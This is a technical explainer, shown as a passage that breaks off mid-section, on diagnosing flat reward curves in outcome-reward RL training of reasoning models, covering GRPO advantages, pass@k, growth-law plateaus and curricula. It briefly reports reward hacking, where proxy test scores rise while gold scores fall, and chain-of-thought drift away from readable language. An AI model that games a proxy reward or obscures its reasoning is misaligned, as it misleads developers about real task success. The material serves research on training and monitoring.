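# Monitoring outcome-reward reinforcement learning runs when the reward curve stays flat

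## How outcome-reward training works and what a flat curve can hide

Reasoning models are language models that write out their working, often at length, before they answer. Developers train them largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, each attempt gets a score, and the training software adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make high-scoring attempts more likely. An outcome reward is a score that depends only on the final result, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. The method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) when a program, such as an answer checker or a unit test, gives the score. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were the first models trained successfully this way, and the rest of the industry soon adopted the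 method.

Engineers follow a run by plotting average reward against training steps. On a task the model can already do some of the time, the curve usually climbs early. On a hard task, it can stay near zero for hundreds of steps and then jump. During this plateau, the engineers are paying for computing time, but they can't tell from the curve whether the model is about to improve, is unable to improve, or is changing in a way nobody intended.

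### From prompt to update

Suppose the prompt asks for the sum of all primes below 20, an example from Lambert. The model lists the primes, adds them up and puts 77 in a box at the end. A short program extracts the boxed number, compares it with the stored answer and returns 1. The reward doesn't depend on how the model reached the answer. For a coding task, the program runs the model's code against unit tests and typically returns 1 only if every test passes, though some setups give partial credit for each test passed.

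*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of running this kind of training on one or a few graphics processors, breaks a training step into stages. The software draws a batch of prompts. For each prompt, the current model writes a group of complete attempts, called rollouts, sampling each token (a word or piece of a word) from its predicted probabilities so that the attempts differ. The checker scores every rollout. The software then converts the scores into advantages, which measure how much better or worse each rollout did than the others for the same prompt. Finally, it updates the weights to raise the probability of tokens in above-average rollouts and lower it for tokens in below-average ones, with a cap on how far one step can push any token's probability. The updated model writes the next batch of rollouts.

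The usual way to compute the advantage comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Earlier methods trained a second network to estimate how well the model should be expected to do on a prompt. GRPO uses the average of the group instead. For rollout i with reward rᵢ, the advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

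Every token in the rollout receives the same advantage, so a correct answer credits all the working that preceded it, including any wrong turns.

Take a group of 16 rollouts in which one is correct. The mean reward is 1/16, or 0.0625, and the standard deviation is about 0.242. The success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.0625) / 0.242, about +3.9. Each failure gets (0 − 0.0625) / 0.242, about −0.26. If all 16 fail, the mean is zero, every reward equals the mean, and every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is then zero as well, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator.)

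| Correct rollouts out of 16 | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | 0.0625 | 0.242 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 16 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none to score |

A lone success therefore gets nearly four times the weight of a success in an evenly split group, but the model rarely produces one on a very hard prompt. Only an informative group, one whose rewards are not all equal, yields a learning signal. *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) gives the probability that a group of N rollouts is informative as 1 − pᴺ − (1 − p)ᴺ, where p is the probability that the model solves the prompt. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) approximates this as N times p for very hard prompts. With 16 rollouts and a success rate of one in a thousand, about 1.6%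 of groups are informative.

An all-failed group can still change the weights. The original GRPO objective also contains a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the one that training started from. This penalty remains when the advantages are zero, and *VeriGate* (2026) warns that the resulting updates can make the model drift or even unlearn on hard prompts. *AgentMath* (2025), among others, omits the penalty to encourage exploration. Without the penalty or any other extra term in the objective, a batch containing only failures produces no update.

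### Measures beyond average reward

With a reward of 0 or 1, average reward is just the share of single attempts that succeed. Pass@k asks for less: it is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. The standard estimate, from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), draws n attempts, counts the c correct ones, and computes the chance that a random selection of k of them contains a success:

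pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 2 correct attempts out of 100, pass@1 is 2% and pass@10 is about 19%. The estimate assumes that the attempts are independent draws from the model for the same prompt, a condition that *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses because some evaluations of coding systems break it.

Two other quantities describe the model's probabilities without measuring correctness. Policy entropy is the model's average uncertainty about the next token, measured over its own rollouts. It is zero at a position where the model puts all its probability on one token, and about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) where it splits evenly between two. When entropy is very low, repeated attempts at a prompt tend to be similar, so sampling more of them adds little. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is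 from another. In a training run, it usually compares the current model with the starting model. For each token in text the current model writes, we take the logarithm of the current model's probability divided by the starting model's, then average the results. KL divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. A large value means training has changed the model a lot, but not necessarily for the better.

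Researchers can also take measurements inside the model. For every token, each layer of the network computes a long list of numbers called activations. An activation probe is a small classifier, often a weighted sum, that turns these numbers into a score for some property. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) trained such probes to flag responses that were about to start repeating endlessly. Researchers commonly grade a probe, or any other detector, by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

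Lastly, the score used in training, called the proxy reward, may not match the task the developers intended. The gold reward is a more trustworthy score of that task, which training does not use. Earning a high proxy reward without doing the intended task is called reward hacking. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) used an incomplete set of software tests as the proxy and a complete set as the gold standard. In its diagnostic set, a program counted as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the proxy tests and under 0.1 on the gold tests.

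### What may lie behind a flat line

The simplest possible explanation for a flat reward curve is that there is no learning signal. Verma describes a run whose reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps. The task was far too hard for the base model, so every attempt in every group failed and every advantage was zero. More steps would have helped only if an attempt had succeeded by luck. The fix was to start with an easier task and gradually increase the difficulty.

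But a run can also be learning too slowly for the reward curve to show it. Consider a step of 48 prompts with 16 rollouts each, or 768 rollouts, the default in *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025). At a success rate of one in a thousand, the average step contains 0.8 successes; if the rate doubles, it contains 1.5. On a plot that runs from 0 to 1, both rates look like zero, and chance variation between steps is larger than the difference. Sun and colleagues first warmed up one run with partial credit, then recorded about 450 steps with a success rate below 1% before it jumped. Verma nearly stopped a healthy run for this reason. The run was training a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, and 70% of its steps showed zero reward and zero loss because every group had failed. The model was improving steadily on the other steps.

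A fault in the run can also keep the reward curve flat. In Verma's first attempt at an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown, a limit of 256 tokens cut off every rollout before it finished, so the checker never received a complete answer and the reward stayed at zero regardless of the model's ability. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, truncation fell to about 3% and the reward reached 2.96 out of a maximum of roughly 3.

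The remaining possibility is that the model's behavior is changing in ways that do not affect the reward. Outcome reward does not directly score the chain of thought, the reasoning text before the answer. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, proved that under such a reward this text can move arbitrarily far from human language without lowering expected reward. They also trained three small models on grade-school mathematics and had other models try to guess each answer from part of the reasoning. For two of the three, the reasoning was harder to follow after RLVR than after supervised training on worked solutions. The exception was a Qwen model that could solve many of the problems before training.

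However, accuracy rose in all of those runs, so they do not show how much drift to expect on a plateau. There is reason to expect less, since GRPO's gradients are sparse and the weights cannot move far when a task is too hard, as Sullivan and Koller point out. Changes that the reward curve does not show still need some source of updates, such as an occasional informative group or the penalty term that *VeriGate* describes. They are less of a concern in a run where every group fails and the objective contains only the reward term.

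When reward jumps at the end of a plateau, the model may have found a real solution or an exploit. In the main experiment of Beigi and colleagues, the pass rate on the proxy tests climbed to 0.86, while the rate on the gold tests peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12. Someone who saw only the proxy curve would have concluded that the run had succeeded. The experiment does not show an exploit ending a long plateau, because its reward gave partial credit, but a proxy reward curve would be just as ambiguous in that case.

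### Two tests for a warning signal

Entropy, KL divergence, probe scores and similar signals are useful on a plateau only if they provide information that the reward curve does not. That depends first on whether the signal moves before the reward does. To test this, a study has to define an onset, the first training step at which the rate of some behavior crosses a stated threshold. The lead time is the number of steps between the warning and the onset.

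A monitor can have a high detection score and still give little or no warning. In the repeating loops that De Negri and colleagues studied, a rule that checked only whether a response had hit its length limit achieved an almost perfect AUROC, although it could fire only when the response was over. Probes with nearly equal AUROC differed widely in how much warning they gave. Those results concern tokens within a single response, but the same problem arises across training steps. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) used activations to detect when training on a narrow set of bad examples was making a model misbehave more broadly. Their monitor reached an AUROC of 0.989 and fired at or before the onset in 20 of 24 harmful runs, but an alarm at the same checkpoint as the onset has a lead time of zero. The training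 was also supervised, so there was no reward curve to compare against.

The same problem arises in clinical psychology, where researchers who look for early signs of sudden change in a patient's condition often track whether a measurement becomes more variable. *Examining the research methods of early warning signals in clinical psychology* explains that the sudden change itself raises the variability, so a calculation that includes data from after the change will find a "warning" whether or not one existed. A reinforcement learning study makes the same mistake if it averages a signal over a window containing the jump. A quantity that declines steadily from the first step can also mislead, because it will precede every late jump without predicting any of them. De Negri and colleagues guard against a similar error by comparing their probes with alarms raised at random.

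The other test is how often the signal moves when nothing follows. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identified classes of systems that always show the standard warning signs but never undergo an abrupt transition. Nghiem and colleagues kept false alarms to 2% of safe checkpoints on their main held-out data, but they found that harmless training can shift a model's activations substantially, so the size of an internal change is weak evidence by itself. De Negri and colleagues choose an acceptable false-alarm rate in advance (5% of healthy responses in their main results), set the threshold on separate data, and only then measure how early the alarms come.

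Even a modest false-alarm rate can make a signal unreliable if jumps are uncommon. Suppose that 20 of 100 flat runs will eventually jump, and that a signal appears in 90% of those and in 20% of the others. It will appear in 34 runs, of which 18 go on to jump, so an engineer who keeps a run going because of the signal will be right about 53% of the time. Estimating these rates requires records of runs that stayed flat to the end. Such records are scarce, and Verma describes the published record in this field as the small fraction of runs that worked.

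## Why reward stays near zero and then jumps

Training on an outcome reward creates a feedback loop. The model learns from its successes, so when successes are rare it learns slowly, which keeps them rare. This loop is enough to produce a long flat stretch in the reward curve and then a steep rise, even if the model learns throughout and nothing special happens when the curve turns upward.

### Growth when success is rare

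The simplest case is an idealization: one task, and a model with a single adjustable number θ that sets its probability of success,

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

This S-shaped function, the sigmoid, approaches 0 when θ is very negative and 1 when θ is large. With a reward of 1 or 0, the expected reward is simply p. Gradient ascent moves θ in proportion to the slope of the expected reward, and the slope of the sigmoid is p(1 − p), so

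dθ/dt = η p(1 − p)

where t is training time and η is the learning rate. The success probability then changes at the slope of the sigmoid times the speed of θ:

dp/dt = η p²(1 − p)²

When p is small, it grows at a rate proportional to p². One factor of p reflects how rarely the model produces a success to learn from. The other arises because the sigmoid is flat where p is near zero, so changing θ barely changes p. Growth is about 60,000 times faster at p = 0.5 than at p = 0.001.

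Solving the equation gives the time needed to get from a starting probability p₀ to 50%:

T = (1/η) [1/p₀ − 1/(1 − p₀) + 2 ln((1 − p₀)/p₀)]

For small p₀ the first term dominates, so starting with a tenth of the success rate makes the wait about ten times as long. Suppose a run starts at p₀ = 0.001 and reaches 50% at step 500. Its success rate is still only 0.2% at step 250, and it doesn't cross 1% until step 447, about 89% of the way through. It then crosses 10% at step 493 and 90% at step 507. The same equation governs every step, even though the plot looks as if something happened around step 500.

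*Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) derived this growth term for a minimal reinforcement learning problem with two situations and two possible actions. It also analyzed supervised training, in which the model learns from correct answers directly. The update then no longer depends on how often the model would have found the answer itself. This removes one factor of p and, in the paper's analysis, the plateaus as well. In the one-parameter case, supervised training reaches 50% about 128 times sooner at the same learning rate.

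They mainly studied a model that learns several tasks with shared parameters. If the tasks compete, progress on the strongest one slows or even reverses progress on the others, and the next task starts to improve only when the first is nearly learned. By then, the next task's success rate may be very low, so another long plateau follows. In their simulations with eight competing tasks, performance rose in steps, and each plateau took exponentially longer to escape than the one before.

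### What GRPO changes

The equation above describes plain gradient ascent on expected reward. GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation gives rare successes more weight. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, showed that with very large groups this amounts to gradient ascent on 2 arcsin(√p) in place of p. The slope of that function is larger than the slope of p by a factor of 1/√(p(1 − p)), so the growth law becomes

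dp/dt = η (p(1 − p))^1.5

Growth still slows near zero, but less severely. The share of the time spent below 1% drops from 89% to about 69%.

Real groups are small, however. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) derives the same gradient and notes that a finite group replaces the true mean and standard deviation with estimates. At p = 0.001, the large-group formula multiplies the gradient by about 32. In a group of 16, a success has an advantage of at most √15, or about 3.9, which it gets when it is the only success. When almost every informative group contains a single success, this multiplier is nearly constant and growth is again proportional to p². For groups of 16, Davis and Recht's finite-group formula gives about 88% of the time below 1%, nearly the same as without normalization.

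| Training rule | Share of time below 1% | Step at 1% | Step at 10% | Step at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 89% | 447 | 493 | 507 |
| GRPO, groups of 16 | 88% | 439 | 489 | 511 |
| GRPO, very large groups | 69% | 344 | 458 | 542 |

*Each row starts at p = 0.001 and sets the learning rate so that the run reaches 50% at step 500.*

At the same learning rate, GRPO with groups of 16 reaches 50% nearly four times sooner than plain gradient ascent, and GRPO with very large groups about 16 times sooner. Ordinary group sizes therefore shorten the plateau but don't make the jump much less abrupt.

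The slow start comes from small steps and limited sampling, and it disappears in an idealized analysis without them. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) analyzes a version of GRPO that solves its objective exactly in every round, subject to a KL penalty of strength β. Apart from a small smoothing constant, each round sets the odds of success to the reference model's odds times exp(1/(β√(p(1 − p)))). With p = 0.001 and β = 1, that factor is about e^31.6, so one round would end the plateau. But the calculation requires the exact value of p, and a batch with no successes gives an estimate of zero.

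Choosing among many answers can create another difficulty, which the one-parameter model leaves out. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, studied models that put almost all their probability on one mediocre answer. When such a model samples a worse answer, the update moves probability away from it, mostly to the mediocre one. The best answer can lose probability at first, and escaping the mediocre answer can take exponentially long. This trap requires graded rewards, such as partial credit, because under a strict 0-or-1 reward no answer is worse than a wrong one.

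### Too few successes to see

The growth laws describe averages over unlimited attempts. With 768 rollouts per step, a success rate of 0.0001 produces on average one success about every 13 steps, so the logged reward is exactly zero on most steps. Doubling the success rate would halve the remaining wait before the jump, but a success would still appear only every six or seven steps.

When a run has only a few successes to learn from, chance strongly affects when it leaves the plateau, so two runs with identical settings can leave at quite different times. At the same rate, about 2% of 50-step stretches contain no successes.

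A real training set also contains many prompts, each with its own initial success rate p₀. If the model learned each prompt separately, average reward would climb gradually, because the wait before a prompt's reward rises is roughly proportional to 1/p₀ and would differ between prompts. A sharp jump in the average therefore suggests that the prompts need a common skill, so that success on one raises the success rate on the rest.

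Jumps on single prompts are harder to interpret. In *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on 1,024 fixed problems and twice replayed training from the same checkpoint, changing only the random sampling. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of 64 attempts was correct. In one replay, an average of 120 problems went from unsolved to solved and 116 went from solved to unsolved. In the other, the figures were about 118 and 103. If the model's success rate on a problem stays at 1%, all 64 attempts fail about half the time, so many of these transitions are probably sampling noise.

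### A jump on puzzles the model could not solve

The clearest experimental example of a plateau and jump comes from Sun and colleagues. They built DELTA, a collection of programming problem families, partly to test whether reinforcement learning can teach a model a procedure it never produces on its own. Their main experiment used puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 Flash game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the colored tape they carry. They turned the game into a small programming language of their own, so it could not have been in the model's training data.

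In the HAS puzzle family, a program has to accept tapes that contain a given sequence of colors. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the test puzzles with 128 attempts at each. It stayed at zero when trained with plain GRPO and rewarded only for passing every test case. Partial credit for each test passed brought some early progress, but this leveled off after about 100 steps, with fewer than 0.01% of programs fully correct.

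Sun and colleagues succeeded by warming up with partial credit and then switching to the strict reward. After the switch, the run spent roughly 450 steps below 1%, then jumped and converged on near-complete mastery, with a 100% pass rate on the 100 test puzzles. They report that 1,000 steps took about three days on 16 H100 processors, so the plateau alone lasted more than a day.

The growth law predicts a curve of roughly this shape. If the success rate had been 0.1% after the warm-up, the law for groups of 16 predicts that it would reach 50% about 60 steps after the end of a 450-step plateau. With a starting rate of 0.01%, it would take about six steps. Sun and colleagues describe the jump as the moment when the model discovers the key strategy, but compounding growth would produce much the same curve.

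The same pattern appeared on six families of problems in which the model must write a program to simulate bouncing objects. The base model could already solve a few of the easiest examples, so the run used the strict reward from the start. Success on the training problems stayed near zero for a long time and then jumped to about 0.7 around step 200. A 14-billion-parameter Nemotron model also plateaued and then jumped on HAS, so the effect isn't limited to one model family. A run can still collapse after the jump, as one did on a Manufactoria family called REGEX when training continued after it had converged.

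Two changes made the jump on HAS happen earlier. The first, experience replay, saved successful attempts and, when the same puzzle came up again, added up to three of them to the new group. The growth law suggests this should help because each rare success gets used more than once. After the jump, however, the run converged more slowly than the baseline, probably because the saved attempts came from older versions of the model. The second change put the failed test cases into the model's context and let it try again. Combined with replay, this made the jump happen even earlier, but training became less stable and the model often repeated its wrong solution.

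A warm-up isn't always enough. On a harder Manufactoria family, PREPEND, the partial-credit score rose a little and leveled off, while the rate of fully correct programs stayed at zero. With only the strict reward to go on, the start of that run would look just like the start of a run that later succeeds.

### When easier problems help

Another way to get past zero is to train on easier problems first. Sun and colleagues trained the model on basic Manufactoria puzzles, then on one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty, and finally on HAS. Training on REGEX, in which the program must recognize patterns in the tape, led to near-complete mastery of HAS. After training on COMPR, which treats the colors as binary digits and asks for comparisons between numbers, the model's success rate on HAS stayed low. Of the two skills, only pattern recognition is close to what HAS requires.

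Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, found the same dependence on structure in a simpler task. The model receives a list of connections that form a star, with several branches leading out from a center, and must output the path from the center to a given endpoint. A 1.5-billion-parameter model never succeeded on stars with ten branches of ten nodes each. It also failed to learn under all four training methods tested, three of which were meant to help when successes are rare.

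Mixing in an equal number of star graphs with five branches of five nodes solved the problem without changing the training algorithm. Stars with two branches of five nodes did not help, because the model learned to explore only two branches before answering. Stars with five branches of two nodes did not help either, because the model could look up the answer directly and never learned to backtrack. Average reward leveled off near 0.5 in both runs because the model had mastered the easy half of the data and none of the hard half. An engineer could easily mistake this plateau for steady partial competence.

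*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) develops a theory of how easier problems help a model learn harder ones when a run contains both. In the paper's task, the model starts from a given state and applies L operations in order, and the reward depends only on the final state. The model already knows how to carry out each operation, but it has to learn which operation in the prompt belongs to each step. Difficulty increases with L because one mistake usually makes the final state wrong.

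If Δ is roughly the model's accuracy on a single step and d is the number of possible states, the success rate on problems of length L is about

1/d + (1 − 1/d) Δ^L

and the learning signal from those problems is proportional to Δ^L (1 − Δ). Suppose single-step accuracy rises from 0.90 to 0.99. Success on five-step problems goes from 59% to 95%. On 45-step problems it goes from under 1% to 64%. (In the full model, longer prompts also spread attention more thinly, so Δ is lower for longer problems.) The factor Δ^L makes the signal from long problems tiny until single steps are fairly reliable, and the factor 1 − Δ makes the signal from short problems fade once the model has mastered them. Trouble arises when the second happens before the first.

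Huang and colleagues train on a mixture of problem lengths, each R times the previous one. When R is moderate, the model starts getting a useful signal from the next length while it is still learning from the current one, so progress is smooth. When R is large, the model has learned nearly all it can from the short problems before it can start learning from the longer ones. The weak signal that remains keeps improving the single steps, but the reward for either length barely changes until it rises sharply on the longer problems.

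Their Theorem 5.1 makes the second case precise. It calls a length "mastered" when its success rate reaches 99% and "visible" when it reaches 1%. Up to logarithmic factors, the wait between mastering one length and seeing progress on the next is

(L_max / η) · d^(C − 1)

where L_max is the longest length in the mixture and C is a large constant that sets both the strength of the single-step skill and the shortest length. The rise from visible to mastered takes at most about (L_max / η) · L steps, where L is the new length. When d is large, this is far shorter than the wait. A companion result for moderate R replaces the exponent C − 1 with (1 − C/(C + R))C − 1. With C = 8 and R = 2, for example, the exponent falls from 7 to 0.6.

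The theorem rests on strong assumptions. It applies to a transformer with one attention layer, whose other layer holds the single-step skill and stays fixed. It also assumes that attention starts out uniform and that training uses exact average gradients instead of sampled ones. The operations must form a non-abelian simple group, a mathematical structure in which the wrong sequence rarely gives the right final state. "Large R" means a ratio that grows without limit as d grows, so we can't tell from the theorem whether a ratio of 3 or 7 in a real run counts as large. The theorem covers every increase in length except the last.

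To test whether the idea carries over to language models, Huang and colleagues trained two Qwen models with GRPO to multiply whole numbers, using the number of digits to measure difficulty. The 1.5-billion-parameter model passed 90% accuracy within 100 steps when trained only on three-digit or only on four-digit numbers, but stayed at zero for all 1,000 steps when trained only on five-digit numbers. The 4-billion-parameter model easily learned four-, five- and six-digit multiplication when trained on each separately, so the difficulty at which the plateau appears depends on the model as well as the task.

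The experiments then compared training mixtures with small and large gaps between digit lengths. The smaller model trained on either every length from three to nine digits (small gaps) or only three, six and nine (large gaps). The larger model trained on either four, six and ten digits or four, ten and eighteen. With small gaps, accuracy rose in steps, with each length improving sharply soon after the previous one had improved. With large gaps, accuracy on the next length plateaued for a long time, and accuracy on the hardest length stayed at zero until the end.

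These runs support the claim that gaps between difficulty levels slow learning. They are weaker evidence for the predicted jump, because a length whose success rate stays at zero might be on a long plateau or might be impossible for the model to learn. The evaluation used only one answer to each of 200 problems per length, so it could not detect success rates much below 0.5% or distinguish between these two cases. Huang and colleagues also note that their theory varies only length, whereas hard problems may need different skills from easy ones. COMPR failed for this kind of reason, as it taught the wrong skills even though its difficulty was about right.

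### How this differs from grokking

Sun and colleagues call their jump "grokking", a term from supervised learning. Power and colleagues introduced it in 2022 for small networks trained on algorithmic tasks. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), these networks first reached near-zero training error while their accuracy on new examples was no better than chance. After much more training, that accuracy suddenly rose to nearly perfect.

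The two curves look alike but measure different things. In supervised grokking, the network has already fitted its training data, usually by memorizing it, before the late jump in generalization. On a reinforcement learning plateau, the model is still failing on the training problems themselves, and the jump in Sun and colleagues' curves is in success on training data.

While successes are rare, an outcome-reward run has far less to learn from than a supervised network, which gets a correct answer for every example. The supervised network has something to learn from at every step until its error is zero, and penalties on large weights can keep changing it after that.

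Supervised grokking shows that a network can change internally while its accuracy curve stays flat. Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied networks that learn modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. They found that the mechanism for the general solution formed gradually, well before accuracy on new examples jumped. The accuracy curve was flat because it measures only whether the final answer is right. Zhao (2026) discusses this work under the heading of hidden progress in *From Approximation to Emergence*.

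Even there, part of the delay may be simple slow growth. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) analyzes a model that can use one weak but perfectly reliable feature or many irrelevant ones. The model quickly fits much of the training data with the irrelevant features, while its reliance on the reliable feature grows roughly along a logistic curve. This growth takes longer when the feature is weaker. The rate of logistic growth is at first proportional to the growing quantity, not to its square. A quantity growing this way from 0.001 to 0.5 spends about a third of the time below 0.01, compared with 89% under the reward law. On this account, the jump should be more abrupt in reinforcement learning than in grokking.

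### Slow growth or hidden change

During a plateau in reinforcement learning, the success rate p may be compounding at a level too low to see, in which case a precise enough measurement of p would show all of the model's progress. Or the model may be learning parts of a solution that don't yet produce successes, in which case p understates how close the model is to succeeding.

Sun and colleagues used no KL penalty, so after the warm-up any hidden structure had to come from the same rare successes that drive the growth law. The case for hidden change is stronger when a run includes easier problems, because they also produce updates. In Huang and colleagues' theory, the single-step skill keeps improving while reward on the longer problems stays flat.

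Evidence of hidden progress from other kinds of run is suggestive at best. *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology* (2026) reports that models improved during a training phase without rewards, and that they gained more when rewards came later than when rewards were present throughout. But the improvement in the first phase was visible in performance, and it required updates from something other than reward differences. Zhu and colleagues found that failed attempts on problems the model was about to solve showed more uncertainty in their opening part than failed attempts on other problems. That could reflect hidden progress, or just a higher success rate that their sample was too small to detect.

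*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that about 86% of the growth in the model's internal features came before step 50, and that most of it concerned the format of the answer. Features related to reasoning changed later. Early internal change may therefore have little to do with the skill that eventually ends a plateau. The study also traced one apparent plateau to a learning rate that shrank on a fixed schedule. When training restarted from the same checkpoint at a constant rate, accuracy rose again. Under the growth law, a run that needs 600 steps at full rate will not reach its jump in 1,000 steps if the rate falls to zero along a standard cosine curve, because those steps add up to only 500 at full rate.

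Plotting 1/p instead of p, the success rate, can help separate the two explanations. If dp/dt is proportional to p², then 1/p falls by the same amount at every step, and the plateau becomes a straight line sloping down toward the jump. A sudden bend would suggest a change that the success rate had not reflected. The measurement is feasible at a success rate of 0.1%, where 50 steps of 768 rollouts each contain about 38 successes in total, but not at 0.01%, where they contain only about four. Even if growth alone explains the jump, the line may not be perfectly straight, because common optimizers such as Adam rescale each update according to the size of recent gradients.

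A more direct test would compare two models with the same success rate on the target task: a checkpoint from late in a plateau, and the model from the start of the plateau after just enough supervised practice on correct solutions to match it. If only the success rate matters, both should jump after similar amounts of further training under the same settings. If the late checkpoint consistently jumps sooner, it has learned something that its success rate doesn't show. The comparison would need several repeats because chance strongly affects the first successes. Matching the models would also take many attempts. At a success rate of 0.01%, ten successes take about 100,000 attempts, the number DELTA uses in 130 training steps. Sun and colleagues report only that the success rate during their plateau was below 1%, which is compatible with either explanation.

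## Counting rare successes and partial progress

A run whose success rate is slowly compounding can have the same reward curve as a run that is not improving, but their success counts differ. Counting successes takes almost no extra work because the training software already scores every rollout. It is harder to collect enough attempts and to know what a count of zero can rule out.

### The share of groups with a success

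When successes are rare, almost no group succeeds on every rollout, so the share of informative groups is about the chance that a group contains at least one success. For G rollouts with success rate p, that is 1 − (1 − p)ᴳ.

| Success rate p | Groups of 8 | Groups of 16 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.08% | 0.16% | 0.6% |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 14.9% | 47% |
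| 0.1 | 57% | 81% | 99.9% |

With a success rate of p = 0.001 and G = 16 samples per prompt, the share of informative groups, those containing both successes and failures, is 1.6%, while average reward is 0.1%. The share rises visibly above zero sooner on a plot, but if every prompt is equally hard it adds no information, because each success falls in a separate group and both measures count the same events. The share is more useful when prompts differ in difficulty. Suppose a step has 48 prompts and an average reward of 2.1%. The model could be solving one prompt every time and the others never, in which case no group is informative and the run has stalled. It could also have a 2.1% success rate on every prompt, in which case about 14 of the 48 groups are informative.

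A rise in the share from 0.1% to 1% is invisible on an axis from 0 to 1, but it takes up a quarter of the height on a logarithmic axis from 0.01% to 100%. A logarithmic axis can't show zero, so each point has to pool several steps. Pooling 50 steps of 48 groups is enough to make a doubling stand out at p = 0.001, but not at p = 0.0001.

A log can mislead if it records only the zero-variance share, which counts both groups in which every rollout succeeds and groups in which every rollout fails. In a run on the MATH dataset with groups of 8, *EP-GRPO* (2026) found that this share rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late. The paper interprets the rise as a worsening shortage of signal, but a model mastering easy problems would produce the same trend. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) avoids the ambiguity by plotting only the groups in which every rollout fails. In its sparse-reward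 task, the share of these groups started at roughly 90% and fell as the model improved.

There is little evidence that the all-fail share gives advance warning. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compared two GRPO variants across checkpoints and found a correlation of −0.86 between the share of all-fail problems and relative performance. Both were measured at the same checkpoints, so the correlation shows only that they move together, which is expected because both measure success.

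### Estimating a rate from few or no successes

A separate evaluation can measure success more precisely than the training log. The standard estimate of pass@k from n attempts is unbiased because it averages over every possible set of k attempts, and each set consists of k independent tries. *ThunderSync* (2026) notes that when n equals k, the estimate only records whether the model solved each task at least once. A larger n makes the estimate less noisy. *POPE* (2026), a method for training on hard problems, draws far more than k attempts. It also allows each attempt up to 32,000 tokens, so that truncation doesn't make easy problems look hard.

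Putting the observed success rate into 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ gives a poor estimate of pass@k when there are few rollouts. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) shows this with eight rollouts, where one success implies a pass@256 of practically 1 and no successes implies 0. A problem with a true success rate of 5% has a pass@256 of 0.999998 but fails all eight rollouts about 66% of the time.

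When all n attempts fail, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3/n on the success rate p, with 95% confidence. The probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 0.05 when p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Any higher success rate would make the observed failures less than 5% likely.

In Sun and colleagues' HAS experiment, the base model failed all 128 attempts at each of 100 test puzzles. The upper limit on its success rate for a single puzzle is 3/128, or about 2.3%. Pooling all 12,800 attempts gives a limit of about 0.023% on the average success rate. The pooled limit holds even if the puzzles differ in difficulty, because for a given average, total failure is most likely when all the success rates are equal.

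The average doesn't show how the remaining chance of success is spread across puzzles. An average of 0.023% over 100 puzzles could come from one puzzle at 2.3% and 99 at zero, or from all 100 at 0.023%. If every success comes from one puzzle, the model may learn nothing that helps with the rest. Successes spread over many puzzles are more likely to reinforce a method that the puzzles share.

Training can still encounter successes when pass@128 is zero. If the training puzzles had an average success rate of 0.00023, a step of 768 rollouts would contain 0.18 successes on average, or one every five or six steps.

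The same rule applies to failures during training, where it gives an upper limit on the average success rate over the steps counted. At 768 rollouts per step, the 156 steps of zero reward in Verma's failed run would be about 120,000 failures, which puts the limit at 0.0025%, or about one success every 52 steps.

### How many successes a run needs

An engineer who knows the success rate still needs to know how many successes are enough. The most direct evidence comes from *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026), which uses a text puzzle where obstacles block the exit from a room. Each obstacle has a usual tool, such as a key for a locked chest, and an alternative, such as a hammer. The key normally works 80% of the time. In 5% of games in the main experiments, the lock has changed, so the key never works and the hammer does. A failed key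 looks the same either way, so the player has to decide when to stop trying it. After two failures, the probability that the lock has changed is 57%, and switching to the hammer is the better choice.
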